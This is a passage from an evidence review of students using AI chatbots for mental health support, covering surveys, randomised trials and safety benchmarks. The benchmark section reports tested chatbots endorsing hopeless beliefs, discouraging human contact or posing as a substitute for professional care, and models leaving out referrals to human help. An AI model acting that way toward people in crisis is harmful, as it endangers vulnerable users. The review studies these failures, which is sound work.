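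Daswani and colleagues report that non-users at British Columbia most often cited privacy, inaccurate replies and lack of empathy as reasons for not using AI. Anonymity attracts some students while privacy worries deter others because they are thinking of different audiences. Students can confide in a chatbot without friends, parents or lecturers finding out, but what they type goes to a company. "Can a chatbot truly keep our secrets?" asked one Hong Kong pupil, and another disliked the idea that their words might train the system.

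A university's own chatbot could lose the advantage of anonymity. Several students in the *Future Me* research feared that staff might read their conversations and that this could harm them academically or professionally. A Bath interviewee expected more stigma from using a university mental health app than from a commercial one such as Headspace.

Students also fear dependence, though mostly for other people. Hong Kong pupils worried that people who relied on AI would stop looking for human company or professional help. None of the Belgian students used a chatbot daily for mental health support. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public, recruited because they already used AI for this purpose, and 16% of them did so daily. One person in the Reddit study reported spending more than 12 hours a day with AI and paying less attention to sleep, meals and family. We can't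 tell from a single post how common such severe dependence is, but the student samples contain so few heavy users that they would probably miss it.

### Preferences and behaviour

At British Columbia, 52.1% of students considered AI about as useful as professional support, and 23.6% considered it better. The published summary limits the second figure to certain situations, but the questionnaire asked only whether the experience was better, similar or worse. Of the 392 respondents, 156 had never spoken to a mental health professional. If the two percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 60 students compared ChatGPT with professional support they had never received. If they refer only to students who had used ChatGPT for support, everyone who made the comparison may have tried both.

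Other studies found a clear preference for people. Park and colleagues report that the American students and a second sample of 651 adults rated therapists above AI for emotional support, coping skills, help with relationships and personal advice, and were more inclined to use therapists than AI. More than half of the Belgian students found chatbots helpful, but only 18% would recommend them for mental health. The Belgian students were studying applied psychology, so they may have had more faith in professionals than most students do.

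*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, the October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, provides the best comparison of preferences with behaviour. Respondents named up to three sources they usually turned to with a mental health concern, and 60% named family and 58% named friends. General AI tools got 343 mentions and mental health chatbots got 111, so at most 454 people named either. But 638 respondents used AI for mental health in a typical week, so at least 184 weekly users left AI off their lists, as some of Cibyl's respondents did.

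Respondents also rated AI and human professionals on nine pairs of opposites, such as useless and useful, which the researchers combined into a seven-point score. Professionals scored 1.7 points higher than AI for a general mental health concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts. People who used AI for support rated it far more favourably than non-users did, but they rated human professionals no lower.

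The 99 heavy users, who used AI for their mental health every day, or on several days a week for longer stretches, were the exception to the general preference for people. The researchers asked 56 of them about a general concern, and they rated AI 5.56 on average and professionals 5.29. The difference could be due to chance, but the group is too small to show that they value the two equally. It is unclear whether they came to like AI by using it or used it heavily because they already liked it. People who were disappointed would probably have stopped before becoming heavy users.

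Heavy users' reported behaviour had shifted more than their ratings of AI and human professionals. Among heavy users who had ever seen a professional, 51% said they now went less often than before they started using AI, compared with 24% of lighter users. For help with suicidal thoughts, however, even heavy users rated human professionals higher than AI.

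## Trials that tested whether chatbots help

A student who felt calmer after talking to ChatGPT might have felt calmer an hour later anyway. A randomised controlled trial can show how much of an improvement is due to a chatbot, because it also follows similar students who don't use one. Trials with students have mostly found modest benefits over a few weeks. However, nearly all tested purpose-built chatbots, and the researchers often included people from the company that made the chatbot.

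### How the comparison group changes the result

Researchers usually advertise for volunteers, exclude people in crisis, and give everyone else a set of questionnaires. A computer then assigns each student to a group at random. With several hundred students, this makes the groups roughly similar in mood, workload, friendships and other traits, including ones the researchers didn't measure. After some weeks the students answer the questionnaires again. The researchers should count all students in the group they started in, even those who stopped using the chatbot, because counting only those who kept using it would favor the students it suited.

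A chatbot can look effective against one comparison group and useless against another. Comparing chatbot users with students on a waiting list, who get nothing until the trial ends, accounts for recovery over time but not for the effects of attention, a new routine or expecting to feel better. Students also know which group they are in, and those on the waiting list may be disappointed. A comparison with usual care shows what a chatbot adds to the services students already have. On a campus, usual care may differ little from a waiting list, since most students never see a counsellor.

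Other researchers give the comparison group something to do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, for example, compared chatting with Replika to playing word games, which also gave people a daily task. Comparing a chatbot with a second chatbot is a harder test, because both provide conversation. Comparing a chatbot with human help comes closest to a choice that students and universities face, but the result depends on how good the human help was.

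### Kai, group therapy and a waiting list

In the largest student trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of three groups for 12 weeks. One group of 336 used Kai, a purpose-built chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines free conversation with exercises from CBT and related treatments. Another 331 attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with a clinical psychologist, and 328 went on a waiting list.

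In a second paper on the trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, give the average scores, though for 977 students rather than 995. These are the results for anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21, where higher is worse:

| Group | At the start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
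| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

After 12 weeks the Kai group scored 2.35 points lower than the waiting list. It had started 0.28 points lower, so the difference in how much the two groups changed was 2.07 points. To get an effect size, we divide this by the standard deviation, which was about 4.88 across the two groups at 12 weeks:

effect size = 2.07 ÷ 4.88 ≈ 0.42

Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.42 means that the average student in the Kai group ended up less anxious than about 66% of the waiting list, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Effect sizes allow comparisons between trials that used different questionnaires, but they also depend on who took part. The same two-point difference gives a larger effect size among students with similar scores than among a more varied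 group.

Kai users improved by 0.91 points, while students on the waiting list got worse by 1.16, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the groups. Shoshani told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the trial took place during prolonged national stress. Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in the middle of it. Kai may therefore have protected students from rising anxiety more than it relieved the anxiety they began with, and it might do less in an ordinary term.

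Anxiety rose as much in the therapy group as on the waiting list, so Kai outperformed a treatment with no measurable benefit for anxiety in this trial. Each session had about 20 students, which is large for group therapy and might have left little time for any one person's worries. Individual counselling would be a stronger comparison. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), includes a plan for a second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling.

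On a 27-point depression scale, Kai users did 1.9 points better than the waiting list, and the therapy group did 1.25 points better. The difference between Kai and therapy (p = 0.046) was not significant under the strict threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Shoshani and colleagues count Kai's advantage over therapy in life satisfaction at 12 weeks as a positive finding, although its p-value of 0.036 is also above that threshold. Kai's advantage in wellbeing was clearer, at 5.6 points out of 100 over therapy and 8.9 over the waiting list.

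Students may not notice a two-point difference in anxiety. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) put the smallest change that matters to patients at about 3.7 points on this anxiety scale and 3.3 on the depression scale. Kai's average advantage was smaller than that on both scales, but some students gained much more than the average. Among those who began above the usual cut-off for clinical anxiety, 56.5% of the Kai group ended below it, compared with 10.4% of the therapy group and 7.3% of the waiting list. These percentages look more dramatic than the averages because a change of one point can be enough to cross the cut-off.

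The advantage over the waiting list was still about two points at the three-month follow-up, but 36% of the students did not answer that questionnaire. The second paper reports no missing scores at 12 weeks, even though 39% of the students given Kai had stopped using it by then. Almost everyone may have answered because of course credit, or the researchers may have filled in missing scores statistically.

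Lonely students appeared to benefit most. Kai's advantage in anxiety was about 2.9 points for students with high loneliness and 1.1 for those with low loneliness. Students who sent more messages also improved more, but the researchers did not assign anyone to send more messages, so students may have written more because Kai was helping them. The estimate that students spent 82 minutes a week on Kai equals the average number of words they wrote divided by 20, so it seems to be based on an assumed typing speed instead of measured time.

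Dolan also reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted in their registration. This could mean that students felt better and needed less help, or that some put off treatment they still needed. Unlike the surveys of existing users, a randomised trial can show that access to a chatbot changes people's intentions, but people don't always act on their intentions.

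### Flourish and ordinary wellbeing

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an app could help undergraduates, including those who weren't struggling, whereas Kai's students had to be distressed to join. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions, including a community college, to the app, Flourish, or a waiting list for six weeks. Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the student feels, discusses it and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. The researchers asked students to use the app at least twice a week, and on average they used it on 3.5 days.

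By week six, Flourish users reported more positive emotions than students on the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.33. They also felt less lonely, had a stronger sense of belonging and felt more able to cope. Mindfulness and a broad measure of psychological wellbeing held steady among users but declined among students on the waiting list. Flourish had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. That may be because many students had few symptoms to begin with, or because the app did little to relieve them.

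The positive results are fragile. Six of the eight main wellbeing measures favoured Flourish, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, but the researchers tested 12 outcomes. If the app did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹²). Six would be very unlikely, but the measures are related, which makes several positive results together less surprising. For example, a student who feels they belong will usually feel less lonely. None of the six results would remain significant under the strictest common correction for testing eight measures, which requires a p-value below about 0.006.

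The published statistics also imply that about 350 of the 486 students answered at week six, so roughly 28% did not. If students who disliked the app were more likely to stop answering, the results would be too favourable. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the app with a waiting list cannot rule out the effects of feeling supported or wanting to please the researchers.

### Feeling better tonight and being less lonely next month

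Chatbots seem better at briefly improving students' mood than at making them less lonely. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care, as an ideal friend might.

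According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and about 2% in each of the other groups. Without the journal group for comparison, the 2% drop among users of the chatbot, Sam, might have been mistaken for a small benefit.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students expressed less empathy to Sam than to a person, and the researchers suspect that caring for someone else helps make people less lonely. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, while few of Sam's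 users kept chatting.

The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the texting itself. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so they had little room to improve, and the result is a poor guide to severely isolated students. The experiment did not find that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

An earlier experiment shows that results can depend on when loneliness is measured. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to a chatbot each day for a week. Immediately after the conversation, they were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because a daily conversation can briefly relieve loneliness without making the person any less lonely two weeks later.

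Flourish users became less lonely over six weeks, unlike Sam users. Students on the Flourish waiting list also became less lonely, as one would expect in an autumn term, but more slowly. Flourish repeatedly prompted students to do things with other people, which Sam was not designed to do, and Cachia and colleagues suspect that this explains the different results. Neither trial tested that explanation directly. Researchers could do so by comparing two versions of the same chatbot, only one of which prompts students to talk to other people.

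### Earlier trials and the combined evidence

Trials of chatbots with students began well before ChatGPT. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared two weeks of Woebot, a largely scripted chatbot, with an e-book among 70 people aged 18 to 28, recruited through a university social media site. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* gives the trial's effect size for depression as 0.44. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar trial of Tess, another largely scripted chatbot, with 75 students.

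A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, searched for student trials up to August 2026. They found surprisingly few that they could combine, because many papers did not report the necessary averages and standard deviations. These are the trials they list that compared a chatbot with a waiting list, reading material or human help:

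| Chatbot | Country | Length | Comparison | Included in the combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | Israel | 12 weeks | Waiting list; group therapy | Depression and anxiety |
| Unified Protocol chatbot | Japan | 8 weeks | Waiting list; chat only | Depression and anxiety |
| MISHA | Switzerland | 4–7 weeks | Waiting list | Depression and anxiety |
| Tess | Argentina | 8 weeks | E-book | Anxiety |
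| Woebot | US | 2–3 weeks | E-book | No |
| XiaoE | China | 1 week | E-book; general chatbot | No |
| XiaoNan | China | 16 weeks | Self-help reading | No |
| Psy-Bot | China | 7 days | Waiting list | No |

The combined effect size was 0.41 for depression, from three trials, and 0.44 for anxiety, from four. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The figures also depend more on the Kai trial than they appear to. That trial had 664 students, including those on its waiting list, while the others were mostly small pilots. Kai's own effect on depression, calculated from the scores at 12 weeks, was also about 0.41, so the meta-analysis adds little to what the Kai trial had already shown.

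Two older British trials set a harder test than a waiting list by comparing MYLO, a chatbot that asks questions to help people solve problems, with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. They did not find that MYLO worked better. The combined estimate for depression slightly favoured ELIZA, by 0.17, but the confidence interval ran from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's, so either program could be much better than the other. The trials give no evidence that MYLO's design made a difference. Some of the benefit that other chatbots show over a waiting list may come from having somewhere to write down a problem and getting a reply.

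Trials of newer student chatbots can be very short. *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Psy-Bot with 100 Chinese students for a week. A week is long enough to see whether students like a chatbot and feel better while it is new, but too short to see whether it helps over the months that depression often lasts.

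### Wayhaven, Safespace and studies without a comparison group

*Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025) reports an open trial of the chatbot Wayhaven, meaning that everyone got the treatment and knew it. The participants were students with raised depression or anxiety scores at a university in New Jersey. Of 113 eligible students, 50 completed the first two surveys and at least one session, and 41 answered again after a week. Depression, anxiety and hopelessness all fell significantly, and wellbeing rose with an effect size of 0.45.

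That 0.45 is close to the results for Kai and Woebot, but it compares the same students before and after instead of comparing them with a similar group, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Wayhaven. Such improvement is likely when researchers select people for high scores. Moods vary, so students who qualify during a bad week will on average feel somewhat better the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

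In the Kai trial, 46 students on the waiting list began above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress symptoms. Twelve weeks later, 25 of them (54%) were below it without treatment, compared with 21 of 36 (58%) in the Kai group. Kai had no detectable effect on these symptoms, but a study of the Kai group alone could have reported that most students who had them recovered.

Before-and-after figures also appear in publicity for randomised trials. In a trial of American adults, people who used Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, improved more than people on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but this is the change among people with depression who used Therabot. The chatbot's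 effect is that change minus the change among those on the waiting list.

The Wayhaven paper also contains errors. It gives a highest starting anxiety score of 23 on a scale that stops at 21, and its abstract calls an increase in students' sense of agency significant while reporting a p-value of 0.32. The study is more useful as a test of whether students will use the chatbot and complete the surveys, but fewer than half of the eligible students got as far as one session and the survey after it, although each survey paid $20.

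*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* describes an even steeper drop in participation. Counsellors at a Swiss university offered the chatbot to 100 students. Of these, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse, and six answered the follow-up survey. The researchers randomised students to two or four weeks of access, but too few took part to compare the two groups. Because both groups had access to Safespace, a comparison would not have shown whether it was better than nothing.

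The study did find that students used the chatbot most late at night and early in the morning, when counsellors would be unavailable, and some liked having it between counselling sessions. Tulbure et al. (2026) tried a similar combination, adding a chatbot to group therapy for students with mild symptoms. Depression and social anxiety did not improve significantly. Even if they had, the study could not have shown whether the chatbot or the therapy was responsible.

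### Developers' involvement

For most of these chatbots, the researchers included someone from the company that makes it. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai. Two of the Flourish researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes it, and a third advises the company and holds shares. The papers on Woebot, Tess, Wayhaven and Safespace also have authors from the companies behind those chatbots. Sam was a research chatbot, and the researchers say they had expected it to help about as much as a fellow student.

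The two large trials had some safeguards. In one, a research assistant with no link to Kai.ai randomly assigned participants to groups, and the people who analysed the data did not know which group was which. In the Flourish trial, researchers with no stake in the company led recruitment and data collection. These safeguards make it harder to tamper with results, but a company can still influence the choice of comparison group and outcomes, or decline to publish a disappointing trial.

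Registering a trial before it starts makes some of these choices visible. The Kai trial's registration is dated 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. It lists six main outcomes, including substance use. The abstract in JAMA Network Open lists only the other five, and the second paper does not report substance use either. The registration also describes the trial as self-funded, which rules out a direct grant from the company but not Shoshani's interest in its success. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but it makes a repeat of the Kai trial by an unconnected team more valuable than another meta-analysis that includes it.

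### Trials of ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues tested ChatGPT itself, although not with students. They recruited 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment, with an average age of 38, and randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT, a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, or no chatbot for three weeks. People in the ChatGPT group had to talk to it three times a week for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot.

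Compared with no chatbot, ChatGPT reduced depression scores on one questionnaire with an effect size of 0.44, and ChatMind with 0.47. On a second depression questionnaire, which also measures how much symptoms interfere with daily life, the effects were only 0.12 and 0.25, and neither was significant. The effects on anxiety and wellbeing were not significant either. The researchers had not planned to compare ChatGPT with no chatbot, and they did not correct that comparison for the number of tests they ran.

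ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was too small to show that the two are equally good. On the first depression scale, the confidence interval ranged from a 0.46 advantage for ChatMind to a 0.39 advantage for ChatGPT. Many participants also dropped out. According to the text, 92 of the 147 completed the final survey, but a table in the same paper lists 76 dropouts, so the loss was between 37% and 52%. The researchers recruited partly through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and the app's users may have been unusually keen on digital help.

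In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a much larger experiment with 981 adults over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any topic they chose. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment could only compare ways of using it. People who spent more time on it were lonelier and socialised less. But participants decided how long to spend beyond a daily minimum, so this finding, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused these differences.

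### From the trials to students' own use of ChatGPT

Ordinary chatbot use probably also provides short-term relief. Sam did so without a treatment programme, and many people who chose to use ChatGPT for support have described feeling calmer afterwards. Ordinary use probably has no lasting effect on loneliness either, at least for students who are not severely isolated. The researchers instructed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend, and there is no reason to expect that asking ChatGPT about a breakup would reduce a student's loneliness more.

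Kai's effect on anxiety is much less likely to carry over to students' ordinary use of chatbots. Kai assessed students at the start, drew up a plan, sent reminders and led them through exercises each morning and evening. Students were supposed to use it at least three times a week for 12 weeks, but most of the Belgian students who had used a chatbot for mental health support did so only rarely. Kuta and colleagues' result for ChatGPT also came from people who had agreed to a schedule, and it is too uncertain to show that ChatGPT works as well as a structured programme.

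The trials also left out many of the students for whom the effects matter most. The Kai trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Students with severe symptoms are more likely than others to use AI for support, and some use it alongside therapy, but the trials don't show how chatbots would affect these students.

Safety results are even harder to generalize. Licensed clinicians reviewed the conversations that Kai flagged as high-risk and could contact the student. Kuta and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards and reported no safety incidents, but their two chatbot groups included only 104 people. When no incidents occur among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or nearly 3% in this trial. Even if none of the 336 users in the Kai trial came to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 1%.

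ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison groups. Kuta and colleagues told their comparison group not to use chatbots for psychological help, but students waiting for Kai or Flourish could have used ChatGPT. If it helped them, the trials underestimated the benefit of Kai and Flourish compared with no AI. As more students use ChatGPT for support, trials with waiting lists will increasingly compare one chatbot with another.

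Researchers cannot realistically keep students off ChatGPT for a term, but they could randomly choose some to receive encouragement and a short guide to using it for support. Suppose this raised the share who used it from 25% to 55% and lowered the whole group's average anxiety by 0.3 points. If the guide affected anxiety only by getting more students to use ChatGPT, the 30% who used it because of the guide must have improved by an average of one point (0.3 ÷ 0.30). Detecting a 0.3-point difference between the groups would take roughly 4,000 students in each, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for their starting scores. None of these trials recruited nearly that many, but a few large universities could do so together.

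## How chatbots respond to people in distress

The trials measured how people felt after days or weeks with a chatbot, so they provide little evidence of how ChatGPT responds when a student mentions suicide. Company records give a rough idea of how often such conversations happen, and researchers test the replies by sending chatbots messages from invented users.

### What company records show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026.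 At that size, the same percentages would be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people.

If every student at Bath used ChatGPT weekly and showed signs of suicidal planning or intent at the same 0.15% rate as its users in general, that would be about 33 students in a given week. The real number could be well above or below that, because OpenAI's figure covers users of all ages.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The 6% would include a student who asked whether to drop out, but might not include one who only wrote that they felt awful.

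In 2025, Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", a category that included counselling, coaching, companionship and romantic role-play. The later 6% figure measures something different, so the two figures don't show growth.

OpenAI's newer dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026, but its categories don't separate most requests for support from other messages. It divides messages into asking, doing and expressing, where "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. A student who asks how to stop a panic attack is therefore counted as "asking", as is someone who wants a train time. The data also leave out accounts that institutions manage, so they would miss students who use ChatGPT through a university licence.

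### How software classifies conversations

Companies use language models to sort conversations because there are too many for people to read and reading them would invade users' privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the company's method, in which a researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. Software then groups similar answers, and the researcher sees only the categories and their sizes.

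When researchers use Claude to categorize conversations, a badly worded question can put thousands of them in the wrong category, and nobody can check the results by reading the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone dislikes running because they wanted a book recommendation. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a problem in all of them.

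Crises are also rare, so a company's estimate of how many users are in crisis can be far too high even when its classifier is right about almost everyone. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and the classifier catches 90% of them, or 135. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other 99,850, that adds about 100 people. The company would report a rate of 0.235% instead of 0.15%, and 43% of the people it flagged would be false alarms. The estimate can also be too low, since many people hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them.

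### Why a small share of messages can come from many users

About 2% of ChatGPT messages in a 2025 usage study concerned social or emotional topics, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Like Anthropic's 2.9% of conversations, this small share is consistent with a quarter of students having used AI for mental health support, because people send so many messages.

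In mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users who sent 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is an average of 25 messages per user per week, or 650 in six months. If 2% of those messages were emotional, the average user sent 13 of them. If a quarter of users sent all the emotional messages, each would have sent 52, perhaps in five conversations of about ten messages. If only 1% of users sent them all, each would have sent 1,300. The 2% figure fits both cases, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the surveys.

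Anthropic's 6% figure is based on one conversation per user, so the share of users who had ever asked for personal guidance would be larger. If every conversation had the same 6% chance of being about personal guidance, 46% of users would have asked for it at least once after ten conversations (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Some people ask often and others never do, so the actual share would probably be lower.

The same records give a little evidence on whether AI replaces other help. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. The share who had sought other support is probably higher, since users have no particular reason to mention it to Claude. Anthropic also found that some people said they used AI because they could not get or afford a professional.

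### Testing replies to a single message

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one message and examine the reply. For *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels, from none to severe, with five wordings of each. For insomnia, the mildest complaint was tossing and turning, and the most severe was lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night. The researchers sent the messages to eight models and counted how often the replies recommended a mental health professional, another healthcare professional or a helpline.

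The models referred users to professionals much more often when a message described a mild symptom than when it described none. As symptoms became more severe, the models' referral rates changed in very different ways. Mental health first aid guidelines, which teach ordinary people to support a friend or colleague, suggest that referrals should become more likely as symptoms last longer or interfere more with daily life. If a chatbot recommends a professional after one restless night, a student learns little from the same recommendation when the problem becomes serious.

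Referrals also varied with the type of symptom. Sadness and nervousness led to more referrals to helplines and mental health professionals, while physical symptoms such as dizziness led to more referrals overall and more to general healthcare. Benson and colleagues do not assume that more referrals are better. Some students complain that chatbots only tell them to see a doctor, and a good reply to a mild problem might not include a referral.

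### Scoring replies against clinicians' criteria

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested much more than referrals. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. For each conversation, a clinician also set weighted criteria for a good final reply. A language model drafted most of these criteria, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft and added many of their own.

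A reply's score is the share of the available points that it earns. Suppose recognising the crisis is worth 20 points, naming a suitable crisis service 15, and avoiding a lecture 5. A reply that recognises the crisis and doesn't lecture, but names no service, would score 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%.

The median score among 25 models was 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 88.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. The clinicians wrote example replies that scored 98.7%, but they could see the criteria when they wrote them.

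Muse Spark's lead may be partly due to length. Its typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. A student in crisis may not want to read such a long reply. Meta, which makes Muse Spark, bought 49% of Scale AI, the company behind the test, in 2025. The researchers checked whether the Meta model on their panel of three AI judges favoured Meta's chatbots and found no sign that it did.

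Most replies were harmless. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmlessness and 98.2% of those for not moralising, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Models missed at least one step that the clinician wanted, such as naming a particular service, in 35.3% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis.

The researchers read 200 of the conversations in that 35.3% and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though often a generic one, while 5.5% offered none. If all the replies that met every such criterion also offered a route, about 2% of the recognised crises (0.353 × 0.055) ended with no suggestion of human help. Even 2% is a serious failure when hundreds of thousands of people have such conversations every week.

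Rein and colleagues also investigated why models left steps out. They showed each model its own reply beside one that met the missing criterion, asked which was the better message to send, and then asked which met the criterion. The models lost most of their marks on criteria that they could apply correctly but did not favour when choosing a reply. Some of their explanations included arguments for the omission. It remains unclear whether the omissions were mistakes, because clinicians disagree about how directly to name a user's distress or when to push for outside help.

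### Testing longer conversations

Scores were lower for three-message conversations (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%). The longer conversations may have been harder, so the gap does not prove that replies get worse as a conversation continues. Three messages are also far fewer than a person might send during a long night of talking. Other researchers have a second language model play the user, so the conversation can change in response to the chatbot.

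*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 33 models with 200 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. For 160 of the patients, the risks included suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes in combination. The other 40 had no such risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 99.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, at 96.1.

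The chatbots were weakest at asking about risk, which includes whether the person is in immediate danger, what is making things worse, and who or what might keep them safe. Across the 125 combinations of model and settings, the average score for this skill was 79.9 and the lowest was 22.1, while the average for basic clinical judgement was 99.8. A chatbot can therefore sound kind and sensible without asking enough to know how much danger a student is in.

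Instructing models to act therapeutically and giving them more time to reason made almost no difference to their risk scores on average. The instructions raised the score by 0.11 points, though some weak models gained much more, and the extra time lowered it by 0.58 points. Two of the researchers worked at Kivira Health, and one has since moved to OpenAI, whose model had the highest overall score.

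Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested publicly available companion chatbots rather than the underlying models. The team, mostly from a Singaporean government agency, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026. The invented users included teenagers and young adults. Half the conversations involved a user with suicidal thoughts, and the rest involved a user with a specific suicide plan. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, was used to check the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs, discouraging human contact or acting as a substitute for professional care.

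The table shows the share of conversations with at least five instances of such behaviour:

| Chatbot | User with suicidal thoughts | User with a plan | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 10% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 100% | 83% |

The figures for the companion apps Replika and Character.AI ranged from 77% to 93%. With 120 conversations per chatbot, chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5, but not the gap between those two and Grok. Grok usually behaved harmfully even though it recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations. Claude and GPT-5.5 each behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

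GPT-5.5 looks almost perfect in one test and flawed in the other partly because the tests measure different things. Vowels and colleagues averaged scores over many skills, most of which modern models have mastered. Liao and colleagues counted every harmful instance in 20 turns, so one harmful reply counted against a chatbot even if the other 19 were supportive. The products also include instructions and filters that the bare models lack.

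### How far to trust the tests

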